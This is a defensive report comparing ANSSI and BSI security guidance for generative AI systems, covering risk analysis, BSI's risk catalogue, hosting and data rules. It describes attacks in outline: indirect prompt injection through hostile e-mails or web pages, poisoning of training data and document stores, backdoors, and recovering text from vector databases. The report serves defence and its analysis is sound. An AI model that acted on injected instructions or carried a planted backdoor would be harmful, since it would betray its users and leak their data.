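# Securing generative AI systems under French ANSSI and German BSI guidance

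## The two agencies, their publications and how binding they are

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that has learned patterns from a very large body of text and generates new text in response to a written request, called a prompt. Companies and public authorities now connect LLMs to their own documents, e-mail and software to summarise files, answer questions or write program code. This creates new security problems. A model can reveal confidential text from its training data, and an attacker can change its behaviour with a suitably worded prompt. ANSSI and BSI, the national cybersecurity agencies of France and Germany, have each published detailed advice on these problems, and since 2024 they have also written papers together.

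### What the two agencies do

ANSSI, the Agence nationale de la sécurité des systèmes d'information, describes itself as the French national authority on the cybersecurity questions that AI raises. In a presentation of its AI work, it lists certifying security products that contain AI among its tasks. It also helps public administrations and regulated operators (organisations with specific legal cybersecurity duties) secure their AI systems. Its annual review for 2025 lists both businesses and public bodies among those it serves.

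ANSSI's most relevant power here is qualification, in which it publishes requirements for a type of service and recognises the providers that meet them. Its SecNumCloud scheme covers cloud hosting, and its PASSI scheme covers firms that carry out security audits. *Security recommendations for a generative AI system* (2024), the main French guide, contains 35 recommendations. It recommends a SecNumCloud-qualified host for a system in a public cloud that processes sensitive data, has a critical effect on the business or serves untrusted users, and it mentions PASSI firms as possible auditors before launch.

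The Federal Office for Information Security (Bundesamt für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik, BSI) is Germany's federal cybersecurity agency. It works on AI mainly through criteria and test methods because standards for conventional IT do not transfer directly to AI systems, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, BSI's overview of its activities. Companies and authorities therefore find it hard to assess whether a given system is secure enough for their purpose. Auditors need reliable test criteria before anyone can issue a certificate. In 2019 BSI set up a Centre of Excellence for Artificial Intelligence to coordinate the writing of such criteria and serve as the federal government's contact point on AI.

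The centre's first result was AIC4, a catalogue of criteria that an independent auditor can use to examine a cloud service based on machine learning. Under AIC4, BSI sets the criteria and the auditor gives the opinion, whereas under SecNumCloud ANSSI itself recognises the provider. BSI describes its own role modestly in an article for the Deutsche Aktuarvereinigung, the German association of actuaries. *Künstliche Intelligenz als Schlüssel für mehr Cybersicherheit in der Digitalisierung* presents the agency as an enabler, a helper and a partner in shaping the technology.

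### How an LLM application is put together

BSI's main paper on the subject, *Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, 2025), describes LLMs as networks with up to a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A model uses correlations in its training text to compute which character, word or sequence of words might come next in a given context. Self-supervised training usually comes first and gives the model a general grasp of text. Fine-tuning then specialises it for particular tasks.

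ANSSI distinguishes this AI model from the AI system, which is the whole application around it: user interfaces, databases, logs and the code that connects them. Most of the French recommendations concern the system. ANSSI applies the same security baseline to a generative AI system as to any other business application, then adds measures for AI-specific threats.

Suppose an employee asks an internal assistant about the company's travel rules. In a typical design the request passes through these steps:

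1. The employee logs in and types a question. ANSSI calls this text the query, or prompt.
2. An input filter checks the query and can block it if it looks malicious or has nothing to do with the business.
3. The system searches a document store for relevant passages and adds them to the query. The store is usually a vector database, which holds texts as lists of numbers so that software can find passages with related meaning. The technique is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and it lets the model draw on documents that were absent from its training.
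4. The model reads the enriched query and generates an answer.
5. Where the task requires it, a plugin connects the system to other software, such as the company's mail. An LLM-based system that can call tools in this way and take actions, as well as produce text, is an agent.
6. An output filter checks the answer for sensitive information and can limit its length.
7. Logs keep a record of the query, the processing at each step, the plugin calls and the answer.

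ANSSI's diagram of such a system is only an example. Other systems may order the functions differently or lack some of them. Developers, administrators and auditors also have access to parts of the system, and an attacker could get in through any of these groups.

ANSSI divides the life of a generative AI system into three phases. During training, developers select data and use it to set the model's parameters. During deployment, they integrate the trained model into an application, connect it to other software and test it. During production, also called inference, users send queries. An organisation that wants to update its model returns to training, but usually repeats only the fine-tuning or the alignment (the stage that adjusts how the model responds).

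The phases can run in different places. A company could train a model in a public cloud and keep deployment and production on its own premises. It could also buy the model or the entire service from someone else. ANSSI therefore makes the security measures depend heavily on who is responsible for which part.

BSI divides the lifecycle a little differently, into planning and development, operation, and use, and it assigns people to four groups: developers, operators, users and attackers. Alt and colleagues define developers broadly, including anyone who fine-tunes a model or configures it for a specific use, for instance by writing instructions for a chatbot. BSI's precautions for developers therefore also concern a company that buys a finished model and adapts it in this way.

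Some attack terms recur in both countries' texts. An evasion attack is an input that pushes a model in operation into unintended behaviour; ANSSI's term for almost the same thing is "adversarial attack". An indirect prompt injection places a harmful instruction in outside content that the model reads, such as an e-mail or a web page, so the attacker needs no access to the system. Press reports sometimes merge the two. The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats* explained evasion attacks as instructions hidden in websites, e-mails or code files, which describes only indirect prompt injection. Poisoning means tampering with training data or model files so that the model later misbehaves.

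### The publications

The main texts, with the dates on which they appeared, are these:

- February 2021: BSI published AIC4.
- 15 May 2023: BSI published the first version of its paper on language models, originally *Große KI-Sprachmodelle* ("large AI language models"). Version 1.1 followed on 4 April 2024 and gathered the countermeasures into one chapter, with a table that matches them to risks. Version 2.0, of 17 January 2025, added image and video generators. BSI plans to extend the paper further, for example to audio.
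- 29 April 2024: ANSSI published its 35 recommendations in French. ANSSI put the English translation online on 27 September 2024.
- 2024: the two agencies issued joint recommendations on AI coding assistants, which are tools that write or complete program code.
- February 2025: ANSSI led a high-level analysis of cyber risks in AI for the AI Action Summit in Paris, ANSSI's *Développer la confiance dans l'IA à travers une approche par les risques* (2025). French research and regulatory bodies worked on it, and BSI and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security were among the foreign partners that signed the English version.
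- 11 August 2025: ANSSI and BSI published a joint paper on LLM systems and zero trust, a security design in which no user, device or component has trust by default and the system checks every access. One of its central ideas is least privilege, which means giving each user or component only the access its task needs.
- November 2025: BSI published *Evasion Attacks on LLMs – Countermeasures in Practice*. It addresses developers and IT managers in companies and public authorities, as Paganini (2025), in *Germany's BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs*, reported on 14 November. BSI compiled its findings from public sources, and Deutscher Präventionstag's *Evasion Attacks on LLMs* (2026) places the paper's added value in its systematic approach. In the same month the two agencies issued a joint statement on criteria for cloud sovereignty.
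- 13 May 2026: ANSSI listed a joint paper on a software bill of materials for AI, an inventory of the components that make up an AI product. It came out of the G7 cybersecurity working group, and ANSSI credited BSI and the Italian agency ACN with the negotiations.
- 30 October 2026: ANSSI published a short text on agents, ANSSI's *Sécuriser un système IA agentique*.
- By November 2026: ANSSI had also added a guide to RAG systems, ANSSI's *Recommandations de sécurité pour un système d'IA générative à enrichissement contextuel (RAG)*. It deals with the confidentiality, integrity and availability of such systems and with the risks of drawing on outside sources. ANSSI notes there that attackers already exploit some of the published attacks on RAG components.

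Some dates on ANSSI's websites can mislead. ANSSI's English page for the zero-trust paper, *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026), shows 12 May 2026, but *Publications internationales en co-portage*, ANSSI's French list of joint publications, gives 11 August 2025. The English page announces no new version, so the later date is probably that of the web page, not of a revision. ANSSI's newer services site lists the English translation of the 35 recommendations under 29 April 2024, the date of the French original. ANSSI's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* page dates the joint risk analysis to 7 February 2024, a year before the summit for which the agencies wrote it.

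The newer French texts supplement the 2024 guide rather than replace it. The guide's change log lists only version 1.0, and the agency's incident-response team still referred readers to the guide in a February 2026 threat report (CERT-FR (2026)).

### What the 2024 ANSSI guide leaves out

ANSSI wrote the guide for four uses: summarising documents, finding information or generating text from a collection of documents, chatbots, and generating source code. The guide focuses on text output, but ANSSI thinks most of the recommendations also suit image and video generators.

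ANSSI excludes data quality and model performance from the scope. It uses "data quality" to mean business criteria such as the origin, completeness and representativeness of the data, and "performance" to mean the accuracy, relevance or speed of the answers. However, recommendation R24 still calls for performance and quality tests before launch. ANSSI does not say how good the answers must be.

ANSSI also leaves out ethics, privacy, intellectual property, business secrecy and the protection of personal data because they lie outside its expertise. For these subjects it refers readers to other bodies, including BSI, the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, the American standards institute NIST and the French data protection authority CNIL. BSI's paper discusses "privacy attacks", in which an attacker reconstructs sensitive training data, but Alt and colleagues explain that this data may equally be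 company secrets and that BSI makes no legal statements on data protection.

The 2024 definitions do not include agents, although ANSSI restricts what an AI system may do automatically. Campus Cyber, a French hub for public and private cybersecurity organisations, also leaves agents out of its guide to implementing the recommendations, *Guide d'implémentation des recommandations de sécurité pour un système d'IA générative* (2026). ANSSI's October 2026 text begins to fill this gap, but it belongs to a series that gives only condensed advice and refers readers to longer guides for detail.

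### How binding the guides are

Both agencies' guides are advisory. ANSSI provides its recommendations "as is", ties them to the threats known at the time of publication and does not guarantee that they fit any particular information system. It asks IT administrators or security managers to validate them before anyone applies them. BSI does not claim that its paper is complete, and presents it as a basis for an organisation's own risk analysis. The paper adds that some risk may remain even after an organisation has taken every countermeasure, because part of the risk comes from the models themselves and removing it would limit what they can do.

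ANSSI calls the English version of its 2024 guide a courtesy translation, and the French original prevails where the two conflict. An auditor who wants to know whether ANSSI considers a measure an obligation or a suggestion should check the French wording. BSI used a language model to help translate its paper into English, and its staff proofread the result.

BSI has written one catalogue of criteria for generative AI in the federal administration and another for testing AI in finance. In *New BSI Criteria Catalogues*, the German security consultancy usd reports that organisations in other sectors can also use them, and describes the administrative catalogue as a non-binding guide for now. It contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, which has been in force since August 2024, is binding across the Union and takes effect in stages until 2031.

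Some of ANSSI's recommendations nevertheless refer to rules that do bind French public bodies:

- Hosting. ANSSI considers a model as sensitive as the data used to design and train it. For French public administrations it therefore requires compliance with rule R9 of the 2023 "Cloud au centre" circular, the state's doctrine on cloud computing. That rule has no connection with recommendation R9 in ANSSI's own guide, which concerns automatic actions.
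- Restricted and classified information. ANSSI tells organisations never to send data marked *Diffusion Restreinte* to generative AI services such as ChatGPT or DeepL. The marking covers sensitive information below the level of classified secrets, and interministerial instruction no. 901 of 2015 sets the rules for handling it. A separate general instruction, no. 1300, governs classified data, to which the same prohibition applies.
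- Logs. Records of what users typed can contain personal data, so ANSSI reminds readers that logging must comply with CNIL's requirements under the General Data Protection Regulation. These apply to private companies as well.

In these cases the obligation comes from the other text. A French ministry must follow the circular whether or not it has adopted ANSSI's guide. A private company does not break any rule just by ignoring the guide.

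In October 2026, after a series of security incidents involving uncontrolled AI agents, BSI president Claudia Plattner told *Der Spiegel* that AI companies' voluntary commitments were no longer enough. Regulation had to go further, she said, and some body had to check compliance, as Presse Augsburg's *BSI kritisiert KI-Anbieter für laxen Umgang mit IT-Sicherheit* reported. She wanted the rules to start from technical questions about each agent: what kind of AI it is, who owns it, who gave it its task and what it may do.

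## Analysing the risks before building

Both agencies advise organisations to start with a risk analysis that covers what could go wrong with the planned system, how likely and how serious each problem would be, and how the organisation will respond. ANSSI wants the analysis to begin before anyone trains a model. Alt and colleagues ask companies and public authorities to carry out their own analysis before they bring generative AI into their work. They ask the same of developers and operators, who alone can influence many of the risks. In a statement to the Bundestag, the German parliament, BSI added that the analysis should be systematic and specific to the use, because the known weaknesses can have significant effects when a language model is used in a critical area.

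Risk analysis comes before building because some decisions are hard to undo. Once a model has been trained on a document, nobody can restrict which users may see the document's contents, because a neural network has no way to attach access rights to individual pieces of training data. A document that the system only looks up when a user asks a question can keep its access rights, if the storage software supports them. ANSSI therefore wants the organisation to decide at the design stage which data to use for training and which to keep outside the model, and to review that decision each time it retrains.

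Readers who use both agencies' texts should watch the numbering. R2 is a recommendation in ANSSI's guide and a risk in BSI's catalogue.

### What ANSSI wants an organisation to examine

In recommendation R1, ANSSI asks organisations to identify and apply security measures throughout the system's lifecycle, in training, deployment and production, and to take account of its links to other software inside and outside the organisation. For baseline security, ANSSI refers to its general hygiene guide of 42 measures.

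Recommendation R2 is the risk analysis itself. It has five parts:

- mapping everything connected with the model, including third-party libraries, data sources and linked applications;
- identifying the parts of the system that will process the organisation's own data, especially the data in users' queries;
- settling how the organisation and its subcontractors share responsibility in each phase;
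- identifying the direct and indirect effects of wrong or malicious answers;
- considering the security of the training data.

An indirect effect can occur when the system writes content for another application. ANSSI gives the example of a malicious web address that appears in an answer and is then passed on.

The division of responsibility determines which risks the organisation can deal with itself and which it can only manage through a contract or a choice of supplier. ANSSI discusses several arrangements:

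- If the organisation trains, deploys and runs the system itself, the measures in all three phases are its own task.
- If a contractor trains the model, the organisation has to make sure that the contractor keeps the training data confidential and deletes it securely afterwards.
- If the organisation runs a model that someone else trained, it faces a supply-chain risk. An untrustworthy supplier could have trained the model to react in an unexpected way to one particular query. ANSSI suggests auditing the model or keeping it out of critical applications.
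- If the organisation stores its own confidential model in an environment it does not trust, such as a cloud service or a connected device, it has to protect the model's parameters as well as the data.
- If the organisation is only a customer of a finished service, it cannot check how the provider protects what users type. It still controls what its staff send and which mailboxes, files and code repositories the service may open.

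### Attack classes, security needs and scenarios

ANSSI sorts AI-specific attacks into three classes, taken from CNIL. In a manipulation attack, malicious queries hijack a production system's behaviour and cause unexpected answers, dangerous actions or a denial of service. In an infection attack, the attacker tampers with the system during training by altering the data or inserting a backdoor (a hidden function the attacker can trigger later). In an exfiltration attack, the attacker steals information from a production system, such as training data, user data or the model's parameters. BSI's corresponding terms are evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks.

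These attacks can damage four security needs:

- Confidentiality means preventing leaks of training data, user queries, model parameters and additional internal data.
- Integrity means preventing unexpected changes in how the system behaves. It extends beyond the model and its training data to scripts, outside software libraries and configuration files.
- Availability means preventing denial of service and deliberate attempts to degrade performance.
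- Traceability means being able to explain what the system did and hold someone accountable for actions on it. It helps investigators after an incident.

Traceability is the least familiar of the four, since many security frameworks cover only confidentiality, integrity and availability. It is particularly useful here because the text a user types often differs from the text that reaches the model, and an investigator needs a record of both.

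ANSSI then gives six examples of how an attacker could get at a generative AI system:

1. The attacker gets access to a data source and poisons the training data. Once the system is in production, a specific query triggers a malicious action.
2. The attacker gets into the development environment and inserts a backdoor, for example by changing the model's parameters or the configuration of a component.
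3. The attacker gets into an outside service that tests the system before launch, and sends false or malicious results into the process that assembles and releases the software.
4. The attacker sends malicious queries to the finished system to extract training data or other users' queries, or to make the service unavailable.
5. The attacker controls an outside resource that the system consults and returns a malicious response, such as a link to the attacker's website, which the model builds into its answer.
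6. The attacker takes over a plugin and injects commands when the system acts on a business application. Malicious code could end up in the body of an e-mail that the system generates.

ANSSI does not assign these scenarios to its three AI-specific classes. Two of the scenarios, hijacking a test service and taking over a plugin, fit the classes badly because they are intrusions into the software around the model. ANSSI defines infection by the training phase and manipulation by malicious queries, so neither definition quite covers them. An analyst who searched only for the three classes could overlook both scenarios, which is a good reason to use the scenarios and the map of components as well.

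ANSSI's list of possible consequences includes damage to the reputation of a public service, theft of data or model parameters, spread of an attack to linked applications such as internal mail, and sabotage through flaws in generated code. Every analysis has to consider a leak of sensitive data, whatever the system is for.

### From the scenarios to an EBIOS RM analysis

As an example of a suitable method, ANSSI mentions EBIOS Risk Manager (EBIOS RM), its general method for analysing digital risk. The 2024 guide does not apply the method step by step to an AI system. Its material does, however, fit the five workshops into which EBIOS RM divides the work:

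1. *Scope and security baseline.* Participants list what the organisation must protect, the systems that support it and the events it fears, and they rate how severe each event would be. The map from recommendation R2 supplies the systems. The four security needs help to generate feared events, since participants can ask of each item on the map what would follow if it leaked, changed, stopped or left no record.
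2. *Risk origins.* Participants identify who might attack and what they would want. The 2024 guide helps little here. ANSSI describes attackers mostly by the access they have gained and rarely by their motives, so the organisation has to bring its own knowledge of its opponents.
3. *Strategic scenarios.* Participants look for routes into the organisation through suppliers, partners and other outsiders. The division of responsibility shows where those routes begin.
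4. *Operational scenarios.* Specialists set out the technical steps of an attack and estimate how likely it is to succeed. The six scenarios are starting points, to which the team adds its own components.
5. *Risk treatment.* The organisation chooses its measures and decides which remaining risks it will accept. The other 33 recommendations supply most of the measures for the AI part.

The guide contains no scales for likelihood or severity, so an organisation that does not use EBIOS RM needs another method that has them.

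### BSI's catalogue of 28 risks

Alt and colleagues take a different approach. They offer a catalogue of risks for an organisation to go through, with countermeasures attached. The January 2025 version contains 28 risks and 20 countermeasures. It groups the risks by origin, and it divides the attacks again into three types:

| Group | Risks | Number | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper use | R1–R9 | 9 | Failures that occur although nobody intends harm |
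| Misuse | R10–R16 | 7 | Use of a working model for harmful purposes |
| Poisoning attacks | R17–R21 | 5 | Tampering with training data, knowledge bases, model files, evaluation models or pre-processing components |
| Privacy attacks | R22–R25 | 4 | Extraction of training data, stored texts, conversations or a copy of the model |
| Evasion attacks | R26–R28 | 3 | Direct manipulation through prompts, disguised content that deceives a classifier, and indirect prompt injection |

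All 28 risks apply to text models. Six, including indirect prompt injection, apply only to text models. Alt and colleagues think such injections are possible in principle with image and video generators, but know of no realistic case in which the generated image or video itself would cause the harm.

The nine risks of proper use include dependence on the company that develops or operates the model and possible exposure of whatever users enter. The output can be wrong, biased, impossible to reproduce or, if it is program code, insecure. Users may also trust the output too much (automation bias), and the model may give repetitive or incoherent answers because some content dominates its training data (model collapse). BSI expects model collapse to become more common as developers train new models on text generated by older ones.

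One entry in this group shows why ordinary failures belong in a security analysis. An LLM does not separate instructions from other text in its input. If it summarises a web page that contains an imperative sentence, it may carry out that sentence as a command, even though the page's author meant no harm. Alt and colleagues list this under risk R3, incorrect response to inputs. When an attacker plants the sentence, the same weakness becomes risk R28, indirect prompt injection. In either case, an assistant with access to a mailbox could delete or send messages.

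The misuse group covers fake content, impersonation, research for crimes, the re-identification of people in anonymised data and the writing of malware. BSI does not count these as attacks on AI, because the model does what its developers built it to do. Two further entries more directly threaten an organisation that uses the model. Attackers can place malicious program libraries where a coding assistant will recommend them, or get a model to write harmful code for an application that runs it automatically. BSI's example is a website that solves mathematical problems by running code written by an LLM. A carefully worded problem could make the model write code that encrypts a connected database or returns its contents to the attacker.

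Two diagrams place the risks and countermeasures along the lifecycle of a model, which runs from planning through data and development to operation. In the data phase, developers collect, prepare and analyse training data. Development includes training and validation, as well as choosing a pre-trained model if the organisation does not build its own. The first diagram shows a project team when a risk arises, and the second shows when a countermeasure can sensibly begin. Alt and colleagues warn that the order of the phases may differ in a real project.

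In the table that matches countermeasures to risks, careful selection of the model and operator helps against 27 of the 28 risks, comprehensive testing against 25, and protection against model theft against only three. Twelve countermeasures apply to indirect prompt injection, but only two (explainability and informing users) apply to automation bias. These counts don't measure how well a countermeasure works. BSI describes the table as incomplete and some of its assignments as open to interpretation.

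The table needs particular care with knowledge poisoning, in which an attacker inserts manipulated content into the document store of a RAG system. It links only four countermeasures to this risk (selecting the model and operator, explainability, robustness and testing), and none of them controls who may add or change documents. Alt and colleagues mention access control among the classic IT measures they recommend in general, alongside IT-Grundschutz, BSI's framework for IT security. An organisation that picked its measures from the table alone would therefore miss the most obvious protection. BSI also points out that RAG, itself a countermeasure against invented answers, creates this risk.

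### How the catalogue has changed

The total of 28 risks has stayed the same since version 1.1 of April 2024, which can give the wrong impression that little has changed. In that version Alt and colleagues listed 11 risks of proper use, seven of misuse and ten attacks. For version 2.0 they made several changes:

- They merged outdated knowledge into the risk of poor output quality, and merged the tendency to read text as instructions into the risk of incorrect responses. This reduced the first group from 11 to nine.
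- They added knowledge poisoning and poisoning through pre-processing components, which raised the number of attacks from ten to 12.
- They reorganised evasion attacks by the situation in which an attack occurs. Version 1.1 had sorted them by the technique of manipulation.
- They widened "social engineering" (tricking people into giving up information or money) to cover all faked identities, because image and video generators allow new forms of deception.
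- They put the risks within each group in lifecycle order.

The reordering changed most of the risk numbers. R25 was indirect prompt injection in version 1.1 but is the extraction of conversations and stored information in version 2.0. An older risk register that uses BSI's numbers may therefore point to the wrong risk. BSI supplies a conversion table for updating existing analyses, but the two new poisoning risks have no predecessor in it, so anyone who only converts the old numbers will leave them out. Some countermeasure numbers changed too.

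Version 1.0 used "adversarial attacks" for what the later versions call evasion attacks. Alt and colleagues adopted the new term from NIST because "adversarial attack" tends to refer to AI-specific attacks as a whole.

### The Paris risk analysis

ANSSI's *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025) is the English version of the joint analysis for the Paris AI summit. Nineteen agencies from 18 other countries signed it, including BSI and the British NCSC, but no American agency did. It covers all kinds of AI systems and is much shorter than ANSSI's or BSI's own guidance. The signatories begin one step earlier, with the sensitivity of the intended use. They want a system's complexity, security maturity, auditability and explainability to match what the use requires, so an organisation may conclude that an opaque system does not suit a sensitive task.

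They identify five main risk scenarios:

- Attackers compromise the infrastructure that hosts and manages the system, through ordinary technical, organisational or human weaknesses.
- Attackers exploit a supplier, for instance through an open-source library or a pre-trained model. The signatories divide the supply chain into computing capacity, models and software libraries, and data.
- Attackers move from the AI system into other systems linked to it, for example by indirect prompt injection. The danger is greatest where the system is linked to industrial equipment that acts on the physical world.
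- People and organisations fail. Untrained staff rely too much on automation and overlook odd behaviour, or they use public AI services without the approval of their IT department, a practice known as shadow AI. Over time the organisation may lose the ability to do the work without AI.
- An attacker corrupts training data and the system gives wrong answers. This is especially dangerous where a model sorts images for health or physical security.

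The signatories judge that corrupting training data takes an attacker significant effort, because developers' practices tend to make models more resilient. A month earlier, Alt and colleagues had called LLMs particularly vulnerable to poisoning because they are trained on huge volumes of text. The joint analysis also covers image classifiers and other kinds of AI, which may explain part of the difference. BSI nevertheless put its name to both assessments, and together they give organisations no firm answer on how likely poisoning is.

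An appendix contains 13 questions for self-assessment. Some concern the system's purpose and legality, and the protection of personal data. Others ask who has access in each phase, whether the organisation applies least privilege and whether the model itself needs to stay confidential. A manager without technical training could start with the questions about suppliers and consequences:

- What does the AI system depend on, and do the suppliers of data and software meet security standards?
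- What reputation do the suppliers have, and are they financially healthy?
- Is a cloud solution necessary at all?
- Does the contract allow the organisation to take its data back, and could it do so technically and in time?
- Could a malfunction of the AI endanger the organisation?

ANSSI and its partners present the questions and the accompanying checklist as a high-level overview. They provide no scoring and no threshold for stopping a project.

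### A worked example

The following case is invented. A regional authority with 2,000 staff wants an assistant that answers employees' questions from 400,000 internal documents and drafts replies to incoming e-mail. The documents include public notices, procurement files and personnel records, and not every employee is allowed to open all of them. The authority plans to use RAG with a model trained by an outside company, and it has not yet decided where to run the system. An employee would read each draft before sending it.

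Following ANSSI, the authority first maps the model and its supplier, the software libraries, the document store and its vector database, the staff directory, the mail system and the logs. The map also includes every incoming e-mail, because each one is outside data that will reach the model. Several components, including the vector database, will process the authority's own data. The supplier is responsible for the original training data, and the authority for the documents, the access rights and the mail connection. The authority also notes possible effects of a bad answer, such as a resident missing a deadline because of a wrong date in a reply, or a malicious link in a draft going out under the authority's name.

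The corrupted outside resource is the closest of ANSSI's six scenarios to a hostile e-mail. An attacker hides an instruction in a message to the authority, and the assistant reads it while drafting a reply. In an EBIOS RM analysis, the authority would record the disclosure of a personnel file as a feared event, trace the route from the sender through the mail system to the document store, and estimate how likely each step is. Because of scenario 6, it would examine the plugin that connects the assistant to the mail system.

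The authority gets a longer, different list of risks from BSI's catalogue. It can set aside those that concern program code, since its assistant will not write any. At the selection stage, it asks the supplier about poisoning of the original training data and of the model files. Most of the other risks apply directly.

| Risk at the authority | With ANSSI's guide | With BSI's catalogue |
|---|---|---|
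| Hidden instruction in an incoming e-mail | Found: close to scenario 5 | Found: risk R28 |
| Employee obtains text from a file they may not open | Found: confidentiality and access rights | Found: risk R25 |
| False passage planted in the document store | Partly: scenario 1 covers only training data | Found: risk R18 |
| Thief turns a stolen vector database back into text | Partly: the database is on the map, the technique is not named | Found: risk R23 |
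| Employee uses the assistant to identify people in anonymised reports | Partly: considered for training data | Found: risk R13 |
| Reviewer trusts a wrong draft and sends it | Partly: wrong answers, but not excessive trust | Found: risks R4 and R8 |
| Supplier changes or withdraws the model | Partly: unavailability and shared responsibility | Found: risk R1 |
| Attacker takes over the mail plugin | Found: scenario 6 | No separate risk |
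| Attacker falsifies results from an outside test service | Found: scenario 3 | No separate risk |
| Nobody can reconstruct how a harmful reply arose | Found: traceability | Partly: risk R7 covers lack of explainability |
| Assistant quotes a document that is no longer valid | Not listed | Not listed |

The most important difference between ANSSI and Alt and colleagues concerns the reviewer who trusts a wrong draft. ANSSI treats human judgement as a safeguard and wants a person to approve any action with a major effect. Alt and colleagues agree that people should check critical output, but they also list the checker's trust in the machine as a risk. The authority relies on this check. An employee who approves 60 well-written drafts in a morning may stop reading them closely, and a hostile e-mail then needs to succeed only once. The authority should therefore treat the review itself as something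 that can fail. The Paris analysis supports this view, since it also warns about over-reliance on automation.

The vector database is easier to underestimate because its lists of numbers look unreadable, which Alt and colleagues warn suggests a degree of security. An attacker who has the numbers and enough matching pairs of text and numbers can train a model to recover the original wording. For the authority, a copy of the database is therefore roughly as sensitive as the documents.

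BSI's catalogue is weaker on the ordinary software around the model, partly because BSI deliberately leaves that to IT-Grundschutz and its other catalogues. An authority that used only the list of 28 risks would not be prompted to examine its test provider or its mail plugin. By contrast, ANSSI's guide excludes data quality from its scope and only briefly covers cases where the system works as intended but still misleads people. The authority can combine the texts with little extra work by using the EBIOS RM workshops as the procedure and adding BSI's risks as candidate events and attack steps.

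The authority would still have to add outdated documents to its risk analysis itself. A store of 400,000 files will probably hold withdrawn versions of rules next to the current ones, and the assistant could quote the wrong version without any attack. BSI's entry on output quality deals with errors and outdated knowledge in the training data, and its entry on knowledge poisoning assumes an attacker. The Paris checklist comes closest to covering this risk, with a reminder to keep data accurate and up to date. For this authority, whose replies can affect residents' rights and deadlines, a withdrawn rule may cause harm more often than any of the six attack scenarios.

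## Choosing where the system runs and what data may leave the organisation

The regional authority in the worked example has yet to decide where its assistant will run. An organisation can obtain an LLM in four main ways, which differ in how much of its data reaches another company:

- *A public chatbot.* Employees type into a website such as ChatGPT. The provider runs the whole system and receives every query.
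- *A provider's interface.* The organisation builds its own application, which sends each query over the internet to a model that the provider runs. The document store can stay in-house, but every passage that the application adds to a query goes to the provider.
- *A rented cloud environment.* The organisation rents computers from a cloud company and installs the model and the rest of the system on them. The cloud company still controls the machines.
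- *Its own servers.* No data has to leave. The organisation must buy graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of a model's calculations, and employ people who can run them.

ANSSI gives detailed advice on public tools and cloud hosting but has no separate rule for programming interfaces (APIs). It treats all customers of outside AI services as one group, so its warning that customers cannot check the provider's protection applies to APIs as well as chat windows.

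Neither agency tells organisations to run models on their own servers. ANSSI asks for hosting that matches the security needs of the project. Alt and colleagues' questions for choosing a model include which forms of deployment the supplier offers and how much computing power and storage the model would need on the organisation's premises.

Dependence on the provider is the first risk in BSI's catalogue. Large models need so much hardware that specialised companies usually train and run them. Customers may be unable to control whether the model stays available, and they often have no say in how the company develops it. They also depend on the company for security mechanisms and the quality of the training data, often without enough information to judge the risk. If an organisation runs the model on its own servers, nobody outside can switch it off, but the organisation still depends on training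 data that someone else chose.

The second risk BSI lists is that inputs do not stay confidential. Data can leak on its way to the provider, and the provider may read it or train on it. The extent depends on the provider's internal policies and terms of use, and on the data protection law that applies to it. The risk covers everything the model receives while it works, including the e-mail that an assistant manages for someone. If another company supplies the mail function, that company may also obtain the data.

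### What employees may send to public tools

ANSSI's recommendation R34 is one of the strictest in its guide. Employees must never put sensitive data into generative AI services on the internet. ANSSI names ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, DeepL and Perplexity as the best-known examples, and lists the data it means:

- *Diffusion Restreinte* and classified data;
- research that falls under the French scheme for protecting the nation's scientific and technical potential (PPST);
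- personal data, including contact details;
- the company's contractual, legal and financial data;
- IT secrets such as passwords and the keys that give programs access to a service.

ANSSI likens sending text to a public AI service to putting it in the provider's storage. Providers do not always separate customers' data well, and most collect users' inputs to improve their models. Some business contracts forbid the provider to train on customer data, but the customer still has to take the provider's word for how well it protects that data.

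The personal data category has the widest effect in practice. A clerk who pastes a resident's letter into a translation website breaks R34 if the letter contains a name and address. R34 also applies to employees who use a public tool to generate artificial training data, because they may be tempted to paste in real records as examples.

BSI has no equivalent list of forbidden data. Alt and colleagues want employers to tell staff which AI models and applications they may use, for which purposes, with what inputs, and how they may use the results. These rules should be binding, and employers should enforce them by blocking or enabling particular services. Users should also be careful about the data they provide at registration. Some image generators publish the user's name, input and finished image by default, and the user cannot easily delete them.

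ANSSI's list can supply the content of a staff policy, and BSI's advice covers how to enforce it. If an organisation bans public tools without approving an alternative, some employees will probably use them secretly, which is the shadow AI problem that the Paris risk analysis describes.

In recommendation R35, ANSSI advises organisations to review the access rights of AI tools that connect to office software. Such a tool may be able to open mailboxes, document folders, code repositories and video conferences. The organisation should review these rights as soon as it activates the product, because the default settings may grant too much access. It should repeat the review regularly, for example every month, because an update can change what the tool may open. These reviews will take administrators considerable time in a large organisation.

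### Protecting the environment in which the system runs

Five of ANSSI's recommendations concern the environment the system runs in, whether the organisation owns or rents it. ANSSI gives no cost estimates, but the recommendations show where the organisation would spend money and time.

Under recommendation R10, which covers administrators and developers, the organisation should define which operations need special rights, such as retraining the model, changing its datasets, connecting a new application or moving to another host, and someone must approve each one. Administrators should use separate accounts and a workstation reserved for administration. They should hold only the rights they need and log in with temporary credentials. The development environment needs to be as secure as production. These measures make it harder for an attacker who takes over an administrator's everyday computer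 to reach the model and insert a backdoor. However, administrators need additional equipment and every change takes longer.

In recommendation R11, ANSSI calls for trusted hosting in all three phases. It stresses protecting the training data in storage, in transit and during processing. A model is as sensitive as the data that went into it, so a company that fine-tunes a model on confidential contracts and then copies it to a cheaper host has in effect moved the contracts. Outside hosting also gives attackers another possible way in. ANSSI's director general, Vincent Strubel, told a French parliamentary inquiry into digital dependence on 30 April 2026 that the attacks his agency handles increasingly come through suppliers, including maintenance firms, outsourced IT and cloud services (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 35*, 2026).

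In recommendation R12, ANSSI advises keeping training, deployment and production apart. The separation can take four forms:

- *Network.* Each environment has its own network, either physically or through configuration.
- *Systems.* Each has its own physical servers or its own hypervisors. A hypervisor is software that runs several virtual machines on one computer.
- *Storage.* Each has its own storage hardware or disks, or at least a logically separate area.
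- *Accounts.* Each has its own user and administrator accounts and its own passwords and keys.

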